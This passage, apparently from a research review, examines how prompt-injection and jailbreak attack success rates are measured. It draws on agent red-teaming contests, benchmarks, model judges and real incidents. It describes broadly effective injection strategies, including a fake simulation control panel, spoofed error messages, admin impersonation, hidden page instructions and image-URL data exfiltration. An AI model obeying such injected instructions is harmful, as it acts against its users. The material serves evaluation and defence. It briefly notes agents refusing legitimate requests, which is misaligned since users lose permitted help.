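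The secrecy requirement lowered these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about 53% of those. Claude Opus 4.5's reply passed in only 23.7% of the attempts in which it took the harmful action, which implies that it did so in roughly 2% of all attempts. Without the secrecy requirement, Gemini's ASR would have been about eight times Claude's rather than seventeen times. These higher rates are more relevant for an attacker who wants a payment to go through and doesn't mind the user finding out later.

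Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, at 2.5%, compared with 3.1% for computer-use agents and 4.8% for agents using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts and suggest that these scenarios may resemble the models' safety training. If so, less realistic scenarios may overstate how easy agents are to attack in real use.

No single strategy stood out. A language model sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, such as faking an error message or claiming to be an administrator, and 24 of them had an attack success rate between 3.0% and 4.3%. Most attempts combined several strategies, which would blur any differences between them.

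The comparison between models has other weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with extended reasoning, while the other ten models ran without it. The organizers also asked providers to turn off their safety filters, so the results apply to the models rather than to finished products. Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the contest and advised on its design. Giving the models random names would not prevent bias in the choice of scenarios, but there is no sign of such bias. Claude models were also the most robust in the 2025 competition.

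### Which attacks transfer

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They conclude that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Another possible explanation is that contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in relatively few scenarios, and those may be the ones where every model is easiest to attack. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would help distinguish the two explanations. Contestants also adapted successful attacks from one model to another, which could make attacks look more transferable.

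The most widely effective attack told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. With minor changes to the wording, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 successful versions came from one participant.

### Capability and robustness

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's ASR with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. With only 13 models, this is weak evidence in either direction. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74, which would mean a strong tendency for more capable models to be more robust, to about 0.29, which would mean a mild tendency for them to be less robust.

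Individual comparisons suggest the developer matters more than capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both had science scores of about 85%, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Among the Claude models, the rate fell with size, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues had also found little connection between capability and robustness in the earlier contest. A buyer therefore can't assume the most capable model is the safest to use as an agent.

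### The planned quarterly rounds

When the results came out in March 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) announced plans for quarterly updates through new competitions with new scenarios and current models. That schedule seems to have slipped, since Gray Swan's *Latest News* page shows no post about another round between March and mid-August.

The next public injection contest came in October, seven months after the results. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, offered $300,000 in prizes, with new scenarios every week until 2 November. The sponsors were Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. No results appear to have been published as of early December 2026, so it is not yet known whether newer models did better against people attacking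 them directly.

Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements. Developers may therefore have more recent results than the public does.

### From a contest to a benchmark

A contest produces far more attacks than a tester can rerun on every new model, and many of them are near copies. For the Arena benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. Zou and colleagues took up to five for ART, after a stricter language-model judge had removed doubtful successes. These limits stop one contestant's favourite attack from filling the benchmark, but more of the attacks still come from weaker models because contestants broke them in more scenarios. Attacks on five models make up 54% of the Arena benchmark, while attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 make up 1.6%.

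Organizers then have to decide who may see the attacks. Publishing them lets other researchers check the results and build better defenses, but it also gives real attackers text they can use and lets developers train their models on the test data. Abdelnabi and colleagues released everything from LLMail-Inject, including the code, the defenses and all the submissions. They criticize other organizers for withholding their data, including Zou and colleagues, who had planned a private leaderboard to prevent misuse and overfitting.

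The Arena's organizers published the scenarios and scoring software but withheld most of the attack text. Participating developers receive attacks on their own models and on the four open-weight models. UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), receive everything. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI says it will use the data to improve its own security tests and to advise on future contests.

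The number of benchmark attacks from each model shows roughly how much of the test each group can see under this policy:

| Recipient | Attacks | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 95 | 4% |
| Meta | 957 | 36% |
| OpenAI | 1,229 | 46% |
| Anthropic | 1,294 | 48% |
| UK AISI and CAISI | 2,679 | 100% |

A developer that trained on all the attacks it received would already have seen between a third and a half of the test. It would not have seen the attacks on competitors' closed models, but some of these may closely resemble attacks it trained on, since the most widely effective attack worked on nine models with nearly the same wording. Testers could check for this by reporting results separately for attacks the developer had received and attacks it had not.

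The organizers considered the 95 public attacks safe to publish because the attacks worked on Qwen3 VL but failed on every closed model tested. The public set is therefore a poor test of those closed models, since it contains only attacks that have already failed on them.

### Who takes part and what they are paid for

The 50 most active of the Arena's 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts, and the 50 most successful for about 88% of the successes. If these were mostly the same people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and stood out because they made more attempts. Either way, the results depend heavily on the habits of a few dozen people. The benchmark might contain nothing like the simulation attack if the participant who wrote it had not entered.

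Participation also falls as tasks get harder, so a hard challenge tends to produce fewer attacks, from a more select group. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which only 217 of 504 registered participants attempted anything. About 98% of the active participants solved the first challenge and about 34% solved the last.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people can now attack leading models successfully. The best contestant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots, but setting up an attack on an agent takes much more technical skill. In 2021, Kiela and colleagues had predicted a similar shift towards experts. Wallace and colleagues say they built GPT-Red partly because existing red-teaming is hard to scale up. Contestants also use AI, and one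 told Gray Swan that Claude had written a successful attack of more than 4,000 words on request.

A contest in which everyone fails is hard to interpret for the same reason. After 6,000 attempts failed in one public challenge, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, pointed out that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through.

Prizes affect what contestants look for. The 2025 competition paid for the total number of successful attacks and for speed, and Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* rules offered fast-tracked job interviews to the ten people with the most successes. The quickest way to score under such rules is to find one attack that works and reuse it across models and scenarios. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that many of the 1,433 winning attacks in another 2026 competition used the same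 approach in unrelated settings, such as approving expenses and ordering industrial supplies. This reuse may reflect a weakness that models share, but it also saves contestants effort.

Organizers can also reward difficulty, novelty, and the discovery of over-defense. Microsoft's rules for LLMail-Inject gave more points for harder levels, and the second-phase blocklist made it useless to repeat old attacks. The 2025 competition set aside $10,000 for contestants who found agents refusing legitimate requests, a form of over-defense that a contest rewarding only successful attacks would miss.

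A model that enters a competition late faces better-prepared attackers, so its ASR is not directly comparable with that of a model present from the start. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, when contestants already knew what worked on other models, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have raised its ASR. GPT-5.1 likewise joined the Arena only for the last wave.

### Old attacks on new models

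A benchmark drawn from a contest contains attacks that beat the models available at the time. Some of those successes were partly luck, since Dziemian and colleagues tested each attack only once on each model during the contest. Many of the attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the models they had originally broken.

A larger problem is that the collection is less useful for testing newer models. In the Arena, attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones, so a new model that is more robust than any of the contest's targets will probably resist most of the collection. Its developer may also have trained it on some of those attacks. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic stopped using ART because Claude models had almost reached the best possible score on it. Anthropic's decision came little more than a year after the contest that produced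 ART.

According to figures quoted in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), the replacement test uses 1,130 widely effective attacks in 28 scenarios, and Claude Opus 5 failed within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. Choosing attacks that work on many models should make the test harder than a random sample would, but it still doesn't include any attack that a person wrote after studying how Claude Opus 5 behaves.

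Old attacks can also be used to generate new ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract 12 families of techniques from the successful second-phase attacks in LLMail-Inject, then used these techniques to generate 500 new attacks. Of these attacks, 90 worked on GPT-5.4 Mini and 10 on GPT-5.2, neither of which the original contestants had attacked.

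## What an attack success rate means and when two can be compared

An attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successes divided by a total, and that total can be counted in different ways. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, contestants could try an attack repeatedly and submit it for judging only when it seemed to have worked. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so the ASR is 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission.

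The same contest produced two more rates. One is the share of scenarios in which contestants broke a model at least once. The other comes from replaying the 2,679 benchmark attacks on every model.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 100% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 35.1% | 2.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro looks 17 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 when counted by attempts, but less than three times as vulnerable when counted by scenarios. Both comparisons are correct, but the rate per attempt measures how often one try works, while the share of scenarios measures how often a large group of people eventually succeeds. The ranking can also change. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ASR in the contest, but replayed attacks worked more often on Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%).

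A rate per attempt also depends on the mix of tasks. Gemini's ASR was 16.2% when it operated a computer through its screen and 8.9% when it used other tools. Three of the 13 models could not process images and were not tested on the computer-use scenarios, so their overall rates cover a set of tasks that differs in difficulty from Gemini's.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose a test has $n$ scenarios, and the attacker makes $m_i$ attempts in scenario $i$, of which $s_i$ succeed. The rate per attempt is

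$$\text{ASR per attempt}=\frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

ASR@k is the share of scenarios broken at least once within $k$ attempts:

$$\text{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{at least one of the first } k \text{ attempts in scenario } i \text{ succeeds}\bigr]$$

An attack success rate (ASR) measured per case is an ASR@$k$, even when $k$ is unstated. AgentDojo's fixed template gets one attempt per case, so its ASR is ASR@1. The search by Nasr and colleagues had up to 800 attempts per case, so its ASR is ASR@800.

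If attempts are independent and succeed with probability $p_i$ in scenario $i$, the expected ASR@k is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$ over all scenarios. Suppose an attempt on agent A has a 0.5% chance of success in every scenario, while an attempt on agent B has a 1% chance in half the scenarios and no chance in the other half.

| Attempts per scenario | Agent A, scenarios broken | Agent B, scenarios broken |
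|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

The rate per attempt is 0.5% for both agents, so it does not show that half of B's scenarios are safe from this attacker while none of A's are. Breaking the same scenario twice does not raise ASR@k, so for a given average rate, ASR@k is highest when the risk is spread evenly across scenarios.

Calculating ASR@100 from the average success rate per attempt, or the reverse, requires knowing how the successes were spread across scenarios. A tester should therefore publish the number of attempts and successes in each scenario, along with ASR@k for several values of $k$. The formula is also unreliable for adaptive attackers, whose later attempts build on earlier ones, so the tester has to measure ASR@k directly for them.

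The success rate per attempt also depends on when the attacker stops. Suppose attempts succeed half the time in one scenario and never in another, and the attacker may try 100 times in each. An attacker who uses every attempt succeeds about 50 times in 200, a rate of 25%. An attacker who stops at the first success needs about two attempts in the easy scenario and uses all 100 in the hard one, which gives one success in about 102 attempts, a rate of about 1%. ASR@100 is 50% for both attackers because each succeeds in one of the two scenarios.

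### Comparing like with like

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the tester samples from, and the conditions of the attack, including how many tries the attacker gets. Two ASRs are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (which they call conceptual coherence) and each ASR accurately estimates its own probability (measurement validity). A larger sample does not fix a comparison that fails either requirement.

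One of their examples is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta. A method that varies the model's sampling settings had an ASR of 89%, and the gradient method GCG had 31%. But the first figure came from generating 392 responses to each request and selecting the most promising one, while GCG got one response per request. If each try has only a 1% chance of drawing a harmful response, 392 tries have a 98% chance of drawing at least one.

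Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal numbers of responses. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and two related settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, so the model became less like agent B and more like agent A.

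They also asked Llama 2 7B each of the 160 requests from a large earlier study up to 50 times at a high temperature, with no jailbreak. This worked for 83% of the requests. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had an ASR of 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is uncertain. Still, anyone who reports a new jailbreak at best-of-50 should show that it beats repeating the plain request 50 times.

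Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites charge subscribers. Answering them is correct behavior, but it raises a model's ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably violate it in seven and not violate it in two.

The choice of cases can change the ASR even within one benchmark. Damianakis and Psounis quote an ASR of 30.7% for a fixed attack on AgentDojo with an undefended GPT-4o-mini, while Ma and colleagues measured 58.6% for the same model. Ma and colleagues left out the office suite, which contains 560 of the 949 cases in the current version. In Damianakis and Psounis's own runs on Qwen3.6-35B, the template broke 10.4% of all cases but 24.6% of those outside the office suite. The two studies of GPT-4o-mini may differ in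 other ways too, but a reader who saw only their ASRs might conclude that one attack was about twice as strong.

Software errors can have a similar effect. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox for testing jailbreaks and reports that correcting the way earlier programs prepared text raised the ASR by up to 28%, with the same model, requests and attack. One of the errors let GCG optimize sequences of word pieces that no typed message could produce, so the resulting attacks work inside the test program but not on a real chatbot.

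### Three ways to decide whether an attack worked

| Check | What counts as a success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment state | The harm has happened in the simulated environment, such as a payment leaving the account | Requires a working simulation and a separate program for each goal |
| Tool call | The agent requested the harmful action with the right details | Can count requests that would have failed, and miss other routes to the same harm |
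| Model judge | A language model decides that the output meets written criteria | Its error rate can change with the attack and the model under test |

AgentDojo and DTap check the environment's state, and MetaPI checks tool calls. Jailbreak tests mostly use model judges because no simple program can decide whether an essay gives useful help to a criminal. In the Arena, 32 of the 41 scenarios combined a tool-call check with a judge, and two relied entirely on the judge. Dziemian and colleagues based the judge's pass mark on experience from earlier contests and did not tune it on the Arena's data.

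Changing a benchmark's judge makes it a different test. When Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI on the Arena's scenarios, it broke 14 of 41, or 34.1%. Qwen3.6-35B was both the target and the judge, and it also wrote the injections and simulated the tools. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research showing that models can favour their own outputs, so this 34.1% is not comparable with the share of scenarios that contestants broke.

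Rando and colleagues describe three problems with model judges. First, judges are less reliable than people, and many count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Second, an attack may fool the judge as well as the target, which can make a successful attack look like a failure. Third, a defense may work like the judge. In the extreme case, a developer could use the judge as a filter and block everything it flags as harmful. The defense would then get a perfect score by definition, even if people found many harmful answers that the judge had missed.

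### How judge errors distort the rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. Suppose a judge recognizes a share $t$ of the real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the failures. The expected measured rate is then

$$\text{ASR}=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it measures 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply that on the first system the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, while on the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it, and reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this.

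A tester who knows both error rates for a system can solve the formula for the true rate. For the first system,

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-f}{t-f}=\frac{0.46-0.16}{0.76-0.16}=0.5$$

The correction needs human labels for each combination of system and attack. It becomes unreliable when $t$ and $f$ are nearly equal, because a judge that flags failed attacks as often as successful ones provides no information about the success rate.

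False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.5% and the judge flags 90% of real successes and 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate is about 1.4%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes are false alarms.

The largest recent check against human labels found judges performing badly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People labelled 6,642 outputs that a first judge had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. The paper also tested four other judges on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless. Their average accuracy was below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests, HarmBench's own judge was right only 45% of the time.

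The researchers labelled only outputs that the first judge had flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals and left the difficult cases, so these figures do not mean that judges are close to guessing on all outputs. They also don't show how many real successes the first judge missed. The labellers rated whether the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work, so a judge that looks for usable information might reasonably disagree with them. But an evaluator who counts every flagged output as a success is relying on the kind of output that the study tested.

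False alarms by the judge raise the ASR most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request, collects up to 10,000 responses and counts a success if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, and its errors are independent, it will record a false success in 63% of cases where all 10,000 responses are harmless. In the study's main example, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also considered harmful.

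*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 22%, one flagged output is probably a false alarm, but among five there is a 71% chance that at least one is real, if the judge's errors are independent. Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because they often made the same mistakes. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but removed more than half of the test.

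Most of this evidence concerns jailbreaks. ASRs for injections with concrete goals are generally easier to trust, because a program that checks whether a security code reached an outside address is much less likely to count a strange answer as a success.

### Equal attempts and equal compute

One attempt can take far more computing work for one attacker than for another. Damianakis and Psounis therefore gave each attacker about as much computing work as AutoPI's full search had used on all of AgentDojo, counting any training the attacker needed beforehand toward that total. They measured the work in generated tokens, and AutoPI's search had used 147 million, or about 51 hours on one graphics processor. The target was Qwen3.6-35B.

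| Attacker | Processor time per attempt, with training | Attempts per case | ASR, all suites | ASR, without office suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues' attacker | At least 4.7 s | 41 | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template only | 0.6 s | 601 | 68.2% | 86.9% |
| PIMiner | 14.5 s | 32 | 57.3% | 81.7% |
| AutoPI, full search | 0.6 s | 529 | 42.9% | 73.6% |
| AutoDojo | 2.9 s | 99, then 5 replays | Not run | 62.2% |

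Two attacks did not use the same budget as the others. The version of AutoPI that only rewrites the template used three quarters of its budget, and AutoDojo used about three times its budget, so AutoDojo would probably have done worse with an equal one.

The attackers rank differently when compared by number of attempts instead of compute. On the first attempt, Yin and colleagues' attacker broke 42.6% of cases, PIMiner 31.9%, and AutoPI, which starts with AgentDojo's template, 10.4%. AutoPI overtakes PIMiner at equal compute because each of its attempts uses much less compute. PIMiner also had an advantage that the compute budget doesn't reflect, because it had already built its library of strategies on AgentDojo cases with the same target model.

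How much training time to count toward each attempt is an accounting choice. Damianakis and Psounis measured one of the three stages of training Yin and colleagues' attacker and estimated that all three would take 78 processor-hours. They divided this over 99,000 attempts, which added 2.8 seconds to each. Over ten times as many attempts, it would add only 0.28 seconds. This attacker ranks first even when its training time is counted. If it were not counted, the attacker could have made 100 attempts per case and broken 87.4% of cases.

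Comparing attacks at equal compute is sensible when a developer is deciding which attacker to run on its own model. It is less suitable for judging the danger from an outsider whom a service would block after ten failed attempts. ASR@10 is more informative in that case, however much compute each attempt uses.

An ASR can also have a maximum below 100%, because an agent may be unable to carry out the attacker's task even when it tries. To estimate this ceiling, Damianakis and Psounis gave each injection task directly to Qwen3.6-35B, as if the user had requested it, and ran it 50 times. They took the ceiling to be the share of cases in which the model completed the task at least once. An attacker who succeeds in 60% of cases can improve only a little if the ceiling is 65%, but a lot if it is 95%. The estimate is rough, since an agent might manage the task alone but fail when it has to fit it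 into a longer job. Reporting it would still help readers tell a robust agent from an incompetent one, which they can't do from AgentDojo's figures for Command R+.

Small numbers of successes limit some comparisons more than unequal budgets do. On Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's reported ASR lead of 20% to 50% over the other attackers amounts to one or two cases. It rests on the same handful of successes as AutoPI's lead in coverage on that model.

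### What a result of zero can show

Two tests that both report 0% may provide very different amounts of evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a result with no successes should change a reader's mind. Suppose a system is either risky, so that an attack works with probability $q_1$, or safer, so that it works with the lower probability $q_0$. After $n$ independent trials with no success, the odds that the system is risky are multiplied by

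$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}$$

If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 trials without a success halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one, and 458 cut them to a tenth. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 trials without a success reduce those odds only to 77% of their starting value, and cutting them to a tenth takes about 4,600. Repeated attempts on the same few cases reduce the odds less, because they are not independent.

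A better attack can replace thousands of trials of a weaker one. If an attack works 90% of the time on unsafe systems and 10% of the time on safe ones, a single failure cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If it works 90% of the time on both, a failure gives no evidence about whether the system is safe. Kaur concludes that an attack's value as a test depends on how well it separates safe systems from unsafe ones, and that a high ASR doesn't establish this. Testers rarely know either rate, but they can get some idea by running the same attack on a system known to be weak and on one that has resisted other strong attacks.

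### When the test changes between rounds

Updating a test keeps it relevant but makes its scores harder to compare over time. If a model's ASR falls from one round to the next, the model may have improved, the attackers may have been weaker, the tasks may have been harder to exploit, or a new judge may have counted fewer attacks as successful.

Running an old model in the new round helps separate changes in the models from changes in the contest. Suppose a model had an ASR of 6% in last year's contest and its successor has 4% in this year's. If this year's contestants break the old model 9% of the time, the contest has become harder for models, and the successor has improved by more than the drop from 6% to 4%. If they break the old model only 3% of the time, the contest has become easier and the successor is worse. This comparison can still favour the successor, because contestants may already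 know the old model's weaknesses.

The old model also has to be available. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update hosted models without announcing it, so researchers cannot always tell which version they tested. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes one result. Researchers showed in 2023 that attacks developed on open models also worked on commercial ones, and some of the commercial models later resisted them. Outsiders could not tell whether the models had become more robust or the companies had only blocked those attacks. Schwinn and colleagues propose that companies give researchers access to unchanging versions for a guaranteed period.

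Another remedy is to replay a fixed set of attacks against each model. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the Arena's benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro had an ASR of 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models received the same attacks, but the benchmark includes some chosen because they had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none chosen because they had succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the 29-point difference therefore comes from how the attacks were selected.

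The same kind of selection makes another result more convincing. Kimi K2 entered the contest with extended reasoning on, so the benchmark's attacks against it had all worked on that version. In the replay, the version without reasoning had a higher ASR (35%, compared with 30% with reasoning), even though the selection should have made it look better. Reasoning probably helped the model resist attacks, at least in Kimi K2's case.

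Testers can freeze the attacker instead of the attacks. Damianakis and Psounis used one open model to write the injections for every target, recorded versions and dates, and released the injections. Anyone can run the same attacker on next year's models and get comparable scores. But a frozen attacker becomes weaker relative to its targets, and Yin and colleagues' experiments showed how misleading a weak attacker can be. Testers could use a frozen attacker to follow the trend and a current one to estimate how vulnerable the newest system is.

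Stated budgets are useful only if they match what the attacker did. On the Arena's scenarios, the model writing AutoPI's injections declined some of the goals, so scenarios that the full search failed to break received an average of 378 attempts instead of 529. *AdversariaLLM* recommends recording queries, elapsed time and computation, and reporting the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of sampling responses to it. Most of GCG's effort goes into the search, while most of Best-of-N's goes into sampling, so a single total would hide the difference. The toolbox also saves the exact input to the model at every step. Some models' input templates insert the current date, so the same test can send slightly different text on another day.

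These measures work best together. If the model, the attacker and the tasks all change at once, evaluators cannot tell which change moved the score, even with careful records, so each new round needs to reuse part of the previous one.

### What theory says about repeated rounds

Losing comparability might be worthwhile if every new round led to better models. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies this mathematically for a process like Dynabench's. Each round, researchers train a new classifier on data that include the earlier classifiers' mistakes, and the answer to any question is the majority vote of all the classifiers so far. The theory optimistically assumes that annotators can find every kind of mistake.

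If training were perfect, three rounds would be enough to eliminate all errors. Each new classifier would be right wherever an earlier one had been wrong, so no two would share a mistake and the majority vote would always be right.

In practice, each classifier gets some of its training data wrong. If that share is at most $\varepsilon$, Shirali and colleagues prove that after three rounds the error of the majority vote is at most of order $\varepsilon^2$, provided the starting data are similar enough to the data that matter. For an $\varepsilon$ of 10%, that bound is on the order of 1%. They also prove that more rounds may not help, because for any number of rounds and any weighting of the votes, there are problems for which the error can stay at or above $\varepsilon^2/8$. This is a worst case, and some sequences of classifiers do better. But in simulations with CIFAR-10 and a collection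 of sentence pairs, the error also levelled off above zero.

A more complicated design runs three groups of three rounds, takes a vote within each group, and then takes another among the groups. This lowers the guaranteed error to order $\varepsilon^3$, but nine dependent rounds of data collection are hard to organize.

Random labels cause a different problem if they affect more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples. No classifier can learn these labels, so annotators keep finding "mistakes" on those examples, which soon make up a substantial part of the training data. The theorem covers only classifiers, but something similar could happen to a developer who trains a model on attacks that an unreliable judge marked as successful.

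The proofs address whether models improve, not whether scores from different rounds can be compared. But they weaken one argument for constant renewal, because organizers who give up comparability after the third round have no general guarantee of better models.

### The case for simpler objectives

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field moved from image classifiers to language models. For chatbots, researchers have not agreed on what counts as a valid attack. Under a careless rule, getting the model to repeat a harmful sentence would count as a successful attack. It is also harder to measure how much a defense reduces the model's performance, because a general-purpose model has no single task on which to test it.

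They recommend that researchers state whether they aim to demonstrate a danger in a real product or to advance scientific understanding. A demonstration can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. Work meant to advance scientific understanding should use a narrower problem with a formal definition, as image researchers did with the norm ball.

Schwinn and colleagues propose testing one type of harm at a time, starting with types that are easy to detect, such as the use of slurs. Current benchmarks often combine many types in one score. Some include copyright violations, which some developers never trained their models to avoid, so a poor score may reflect a design decision instead of a weakness under attack. They also suggest training a model to reveal a key only when it receives a secret input, then measuring whether an attack can extract the key. This test needs no judge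 to decide whether an attack succeeded, and researchers know in advance that a successful input exists. Finally, Schwinn and colleagues want academics to concentrate on open models and shared leaderboards, because others can reproduce the results.

They acknowledge that results on simple problems can give false confidence. Image defenses that resisted small pixel changes failed against simple color changes. People also found that rewording a harmful request in the past tense got past most leading models, a weakness automated attacks had not revealed. Models may also change so quickly that a solution to a simplified problem is obsolete before anyone can use it.

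Both papers date from 2025, and some of their evidence is now out of date. Both report that people are better than programs at finding attacks, but GPT-Red has since succeeded in far more of the recreated Arena scenarios than human attackers did. Schwinn and colleagues also expected that few outside researchers would have the resources to break published defenses for language models. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 such defenses later in 2025, but few other teams have their resources, so the concern may still apply.

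The argument for simpler objectives is strongest for jailbreaks, where the definition of success is often the weakest part of the test. Prompt injection tests already have much of what Schwinn and colleagues ask for, since a program can check whether a payment went to the wrong account. However, such a check does not limit what the attacker can write or prevent a company from changing the model between two tests.

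## How well test results predict robustness in deployment

A carefully measured attack success rate (ASR) can still be a poor predictor of how well a product resists attacks in use. The test may use different attacks from those real attackers send and different tasks from those users request. The tester may have attacked the model alone, while customers use it with filters and other safeguards. Attacks and products also change, so an accurate score may be wrong within months. Some of these mismatches make a product look weaker than it is and others make it look stronger, so no standard correction exists.

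### Techniques in benchmarks, contests and incidents

Damianakis and Psounis labeled attack templates from public datasets using PIAtlas, their taxonomy with six classes of injection technique. They counted a dataset as covering a class if at least 5% of its templates used it. The benchmarks commonly used to test agent defenses cover two to four classes. InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench cover two, while AgentDojo and AgentDyn cover four. None of these benchmarks has a template that sets the attacker's request in a fictional scenario.

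Damianakis and Psounis also labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, the contest where people tried to get emails past working defenses, and 13 real incidents disclosed between 2024 and 2026. The first three columns of figures show the share of templates that use each class, and the last shows the number of incidents.

| Class | AgentDojo | All datasets except LLMail-Inject | LLMail-Inject | Incidents (of 13) |
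|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 100% | 99% | 99% | 13 |
| Structural spoofing | 94% | 35% | 76% | 5 |
| Obfuscation | 8% | 5% | 69% | 1 |
| Social engineering | 89% | 29% | 67% | 2 |
| Scenario framing | 0% | 14% | 4% | 2 |
| Output coercion | 0% | 8% | 12% | 2 |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defense favour attack classes that benchmarks underrepresent. The evidence is strong for obfuscation, which is rare or absent in all four agent benchmarks, but weaker for structural spoofing and social engineering. Agent Security Bench supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates in the third column and contains no social engineering, which lowers the average for that class. AgentDojo's templates use structural spoofing and social engineering more often than the contestants did.

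The contest figures also describe the attacks people tried, and the successful ones may have been different. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and one other contest achieved their goal. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that their finding about adaptive attackers is based on a single competition.

The incidents differ again, since none needed more than three classes and only one involved obfuscation. EchoLeak, an attack that could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything, combined a pretext with an instruction worded to evade the product's classifier. Another attack placed a plain instruction in a source-code comment, which made GitHub Copilot run the attacker's code.

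In many of the 13 cases, the attack succeeded because of how the text reached the model or how the data got out. Some attackers hid instructions in parts of a page that people don't see. Others got the agent to load an image from a web address that contained the stolen data. A test suite that varies only the wording of its injections would miss these weaknesses, even if it covered all six classes.

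A deployer therefore has no single "real" mix of attacks to copy. The contest shows how motivated people behave when they can repeatedly try to get past a filter. The incidents are few, and Damianakis and Psounis note that they lean towards systems connected to tools. Security researchers published some of them, including EchoLeak, so they partly reflect what researchers chose to investigate.

### Injections on the public web

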